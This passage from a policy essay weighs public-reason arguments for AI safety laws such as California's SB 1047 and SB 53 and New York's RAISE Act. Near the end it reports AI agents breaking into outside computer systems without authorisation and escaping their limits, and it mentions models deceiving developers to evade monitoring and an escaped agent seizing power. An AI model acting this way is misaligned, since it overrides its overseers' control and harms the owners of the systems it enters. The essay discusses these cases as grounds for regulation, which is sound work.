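The argument is weakest where it claims that these laws depend on an estimate of extinction risk. A legislator could have voted for SB 1047 to prevent a $500 million cyberattack while thinking that talk of extinction was nonsense. Rawls later allowed citizens to argue for laws from their religious beliefs, provided that in due course they also offered public reasons sufficient to support the law. By the same standard, the Assembly committee's reference to human extinction is acceptable if the danger from weapons and cyberattacks was reason enough for the bill.

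It is less clear whether the case for SB 1047 was strong enough to justify the law. No AI model had caused mass casualties by 2024, so this case also relied on forecasts. Security engineers and weapons experts know a good deal about the kinds of attack the bill covered, which makes these forecasts easier to examine than an estimate of the probability of extinction. But the experts could not say how much a model that did not yet exist would increase the danger.

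### Whether inaction needs a justification too

Defenders of regulation reply that inaction also exposes people to a risk they never agreed to, just as failing to regulate the industrial process would. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want restrictions must prove their case. The Assembly committee quoted an advocacy group, TechEquity, which holds the opposite principle, that developers must show their tools don't cause harm.

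Liberal democracies use both rules. A furniture maker can usually sell a new chair without first proving that it is safe, but a drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Rawls's requirement doesn't tell us which rule to use for AI. People accept the rule for medicines largely because untested drugs have injured many patients, so anyone who wants to treat AI models like medicines needs some evidence that the models are comparably dangerous. That leads back to the dispute about the facts, but it no longer follows that the company wins whenever there is such a dispute.

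Ordinary safety law also covers small and disputed risks. Regulators limit exposure to radiation even at doses where any effect is too small to measure reliably. They extrapolate from the harm that large doses do, and scientists disagree about whether this is valid. If governments could act only on uncontroversial estimates, they would have to abandon limits like these. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that radiation regulators at least start from injuries that doctors have observed, while forecasters of extinction have no such starting point. This important difference favours laws on AI harms that resemble past ones over laws that only the prospect of extinction would justify.

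Another reply appeals to the value of survival. Citizens who disagree about religion and the good life nearly all need to be alive to pursue their aims, so it is hard to think of a more widely acceptable reason for a law than preventing everyone's death. This reason doesn't depend on counting future people. But Narayanan and Kapoor object that the government doesn't know enough about the threat, which is compatible with agreeing that survival matters. If naming something that might kill everyone were sufficient, a government could justify almost any emergency power, including Bostrom's freedom tags.

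### Testing, disclosure and the ban on release

A more effective reply is that governments can justify duties to test and disclose without any estimate of extinction risk. Suppose testing a model for help with cyberattacks costs $1 million. The test is worth the money if it has at least a one-in-500 chance of preventing a $500 million attack. That chance is still a guess, but a wrong guess wastes only $1 million, and the results make the next guess better. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that forecasters have little evidence that could change their minds about AI. Requiring companies to publish their test results would provide more of it.

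SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have been harder to justify in this way. The bill gave no figure for an unreasonable risk. American courts often decide whether someone was careless by weighing the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the harm it would have prevented. A company deciding whether to hold back a model worth billions of dollars would have had to make a similar judgement, and a court might later have had to check it. The forecast would then matter a great deal, because an error could lead the company to release a dangerous model or to lose a lot of money by holding back one that was safe enough.

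It is also hard to know how much such a law would achieve. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies try to make AI controllable anyway, because customers want systems that follow instructions. We can describe what would happen if nobody tried to cut carbon emissions, but not what would happen if nobody tried to make AI controllable, so we cannot say how much risk a law would remove. Wiener's office presented SB 1047 as codifying promises that the largest companies had already made. That made the bill easier to justify to those companies, but it also suggests that the bill would have changed their behaviour less than either side claimed.

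### Policies that hold up under many forecasts

Several parts of SB 1047 meet Narayanan and Kapoor's standard that a policy should be worth having whether the risk is large or negligible. Its security requirements against theft would have protected a company's property as well as the public. Employees who can safely report a danger can also report ordinary deception. The bill would also have required a study of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for universities and small firms that could be useful whether or not AI is dangerous.

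Other parts do badly if the risk is negligible. The bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who could train a covered model and to record when the customer used the machines. With negligible risk, this would cost money, reduce customers' privacy and achieve very little. The ban on release might even do harm, because a nervous company could hold back a safe and useful model.

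Their rule is a good guide while we know very little, but it would be a poor permanent limit. Governments require sprinklers even in buildings that will never catch fire, because they know that some buildings burn. So a government needs a way to move from cheap precautions to expensive ones as it learns more. It could write the conditions for doing so into law in advance. For example, developers might have to test every large model, but face limits on releasing a model only if the tests show that it substantially helps someone trying to build a biological weapon. The legislature would still have to predict which results are alarming, but not when or whether a model will produce them.

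Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for forecasts of specific milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs or its performance on realistic tasks, because people can check these and learn who predicts well. A legislature could use such forecasts to decide how soon it needs rules.

### Attention to present harms

Some critics think even this concedes too much to people who worry about distant scenarios. AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from a group that campaigns on automated decision-making, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how longtermists rank them. It argues that polls of experts about unprecedented events seem more precise than they are. Worrying about extinction also seems neutral because everybody opposes it, and this can hide a political choice to give less attention to discrimination, working conditions and the demands data centres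 place on their neighbours.

AlgorithmWatch suspects that a focus on distant risks also benefits AI companies. They keep their profits if AI stays under control, and would have no use for them if everyone died. A company can look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding questions about the harm its products do now. The group would start with people's rights, using impact assessments that include the views of those affected. It would let citizens decide which AI systems they want before asking how to make a superintelligent one safe.

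The history of SB 1047 gives this worry only partial support. Newsom wrote that in the 30 days before his veto he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI. Legislators evidently had time for both kinds of bill, although SB 1047 got much of the publicity. OpenAI, Google and Meta also fought SB 1047, and they had little reason to do that if a focus on catastrophe is convenient for them. AlgorithmWatch could reply that a company may welcome talk of catastrophe and still dislike a law that makes it liable for one. That seems plausible, and if it is right, critics of the industry should want laws on catastrophic risk to be binding.

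AlgorithmWatch also describes a route to disaster that longtermists may neglect, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any large threat. It says this is about as plausible as an AI escaping control, but acknowledges that the claim of bias needs more research. This comparison is a subjective judgement of the kind AlgorithmWatch criticises in others.

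### The laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. In a June 2025 report, they recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. California enacted a second bill by Wiener, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the two bills, using the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

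| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage in some cases | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |
| Tests | Developer must assess every covered model before release | Large developer must publish its own approach and summarise its results |
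| Release | Developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | No ban |
| Outside checks | Annual audit | Developer must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

SB 53 still selects models by computing power, which Newsom had criticised, and the legislature acknowledges in its findings that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future. But the law is much easier to defend against the public-reason objection. It makes each large developer explain how it judges catastrophic risk, follow its own published rules and avoid misleading the public about them. A company that honestly believes the danger is slight can say so, if it has reasonable grounds. The law's weakness is that the company also chooses its own thresholds for concern.

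New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she objected to the bill placing broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the act closer to California's law, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its own AI law, SB 315, in July 2026.

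In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). When OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047, it also said it favoured federal regulation. A national law would save companies from having to follow several sets of rules, but Congress would face the same dispute over the forecasts.

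### What the 2026 incidents add

In 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, entered outside computer systems without authorisation. Legislators had no evidence like this when they voted on SB 1047. They can now cite cases to show that an AI agent may do something harmful that nobody authorised. A reasonable person can dispute how serious the cases are but can no longer dismiss the possibility as science fiction. That is a strong public reason for requiring companies to secure their agents, keep records of what the agents do and tell the authorities when an agent gets out.

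California's current law, SB 53, may miss many such cases. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone will often fall outside both rules. SB 1047 would have covered any case in which a model acted on its own initiative and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Gordon Woo's argument for counting near misses supports SB 1047's wider definition.

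The public will also see little of what companies do report. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker. But if a government cites incidents to justify stricter laws, citizens need to know enough about them to judge whether the government is right.

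Even a complete record would leave the probability of extinction largely unsettled. Suppose someone gives extinction from AI a 3 per cent chance. She thinks break-ins by 2026 were 90 per cent likely if AI is going to cause extinction, and 60 per cent likely if it isn't, because careless companies and ordinary software faults could also cause them. After learning of the break-ins, she should raise her estimate to about 4.4 per cent. Someone who had thought such incidents almost impossible unless AI was extremely dangerous should raise her estimate much more. How much people should revise their estimates therefore depends on beliefs that the incidents can't test.

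We can use incident reports to estimate how often AI agents escape their limits, much as Lipsitch and Inglesby used laboratory records to estimate how often workers catch a virus. They also had models of how flu spreads, which they used to estimate the chance that an infection would lead to a pandemic. Nobody has a comparable model of how an escaped agent would go on to kill everyone. To do that, the agent would have to gain far more power, use that power against people, and defeat their attempts to stop it.

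A long record without disaster would not supply the missing probability either. If a thousand agents escaped and none caused a catastrophe, we could be fairly confident that fewer than three in a thousand escapes by similar agents would cause one. That is a weak limit when everyone could die, and we would learn little from it about more capable agents that companies have yet to build.
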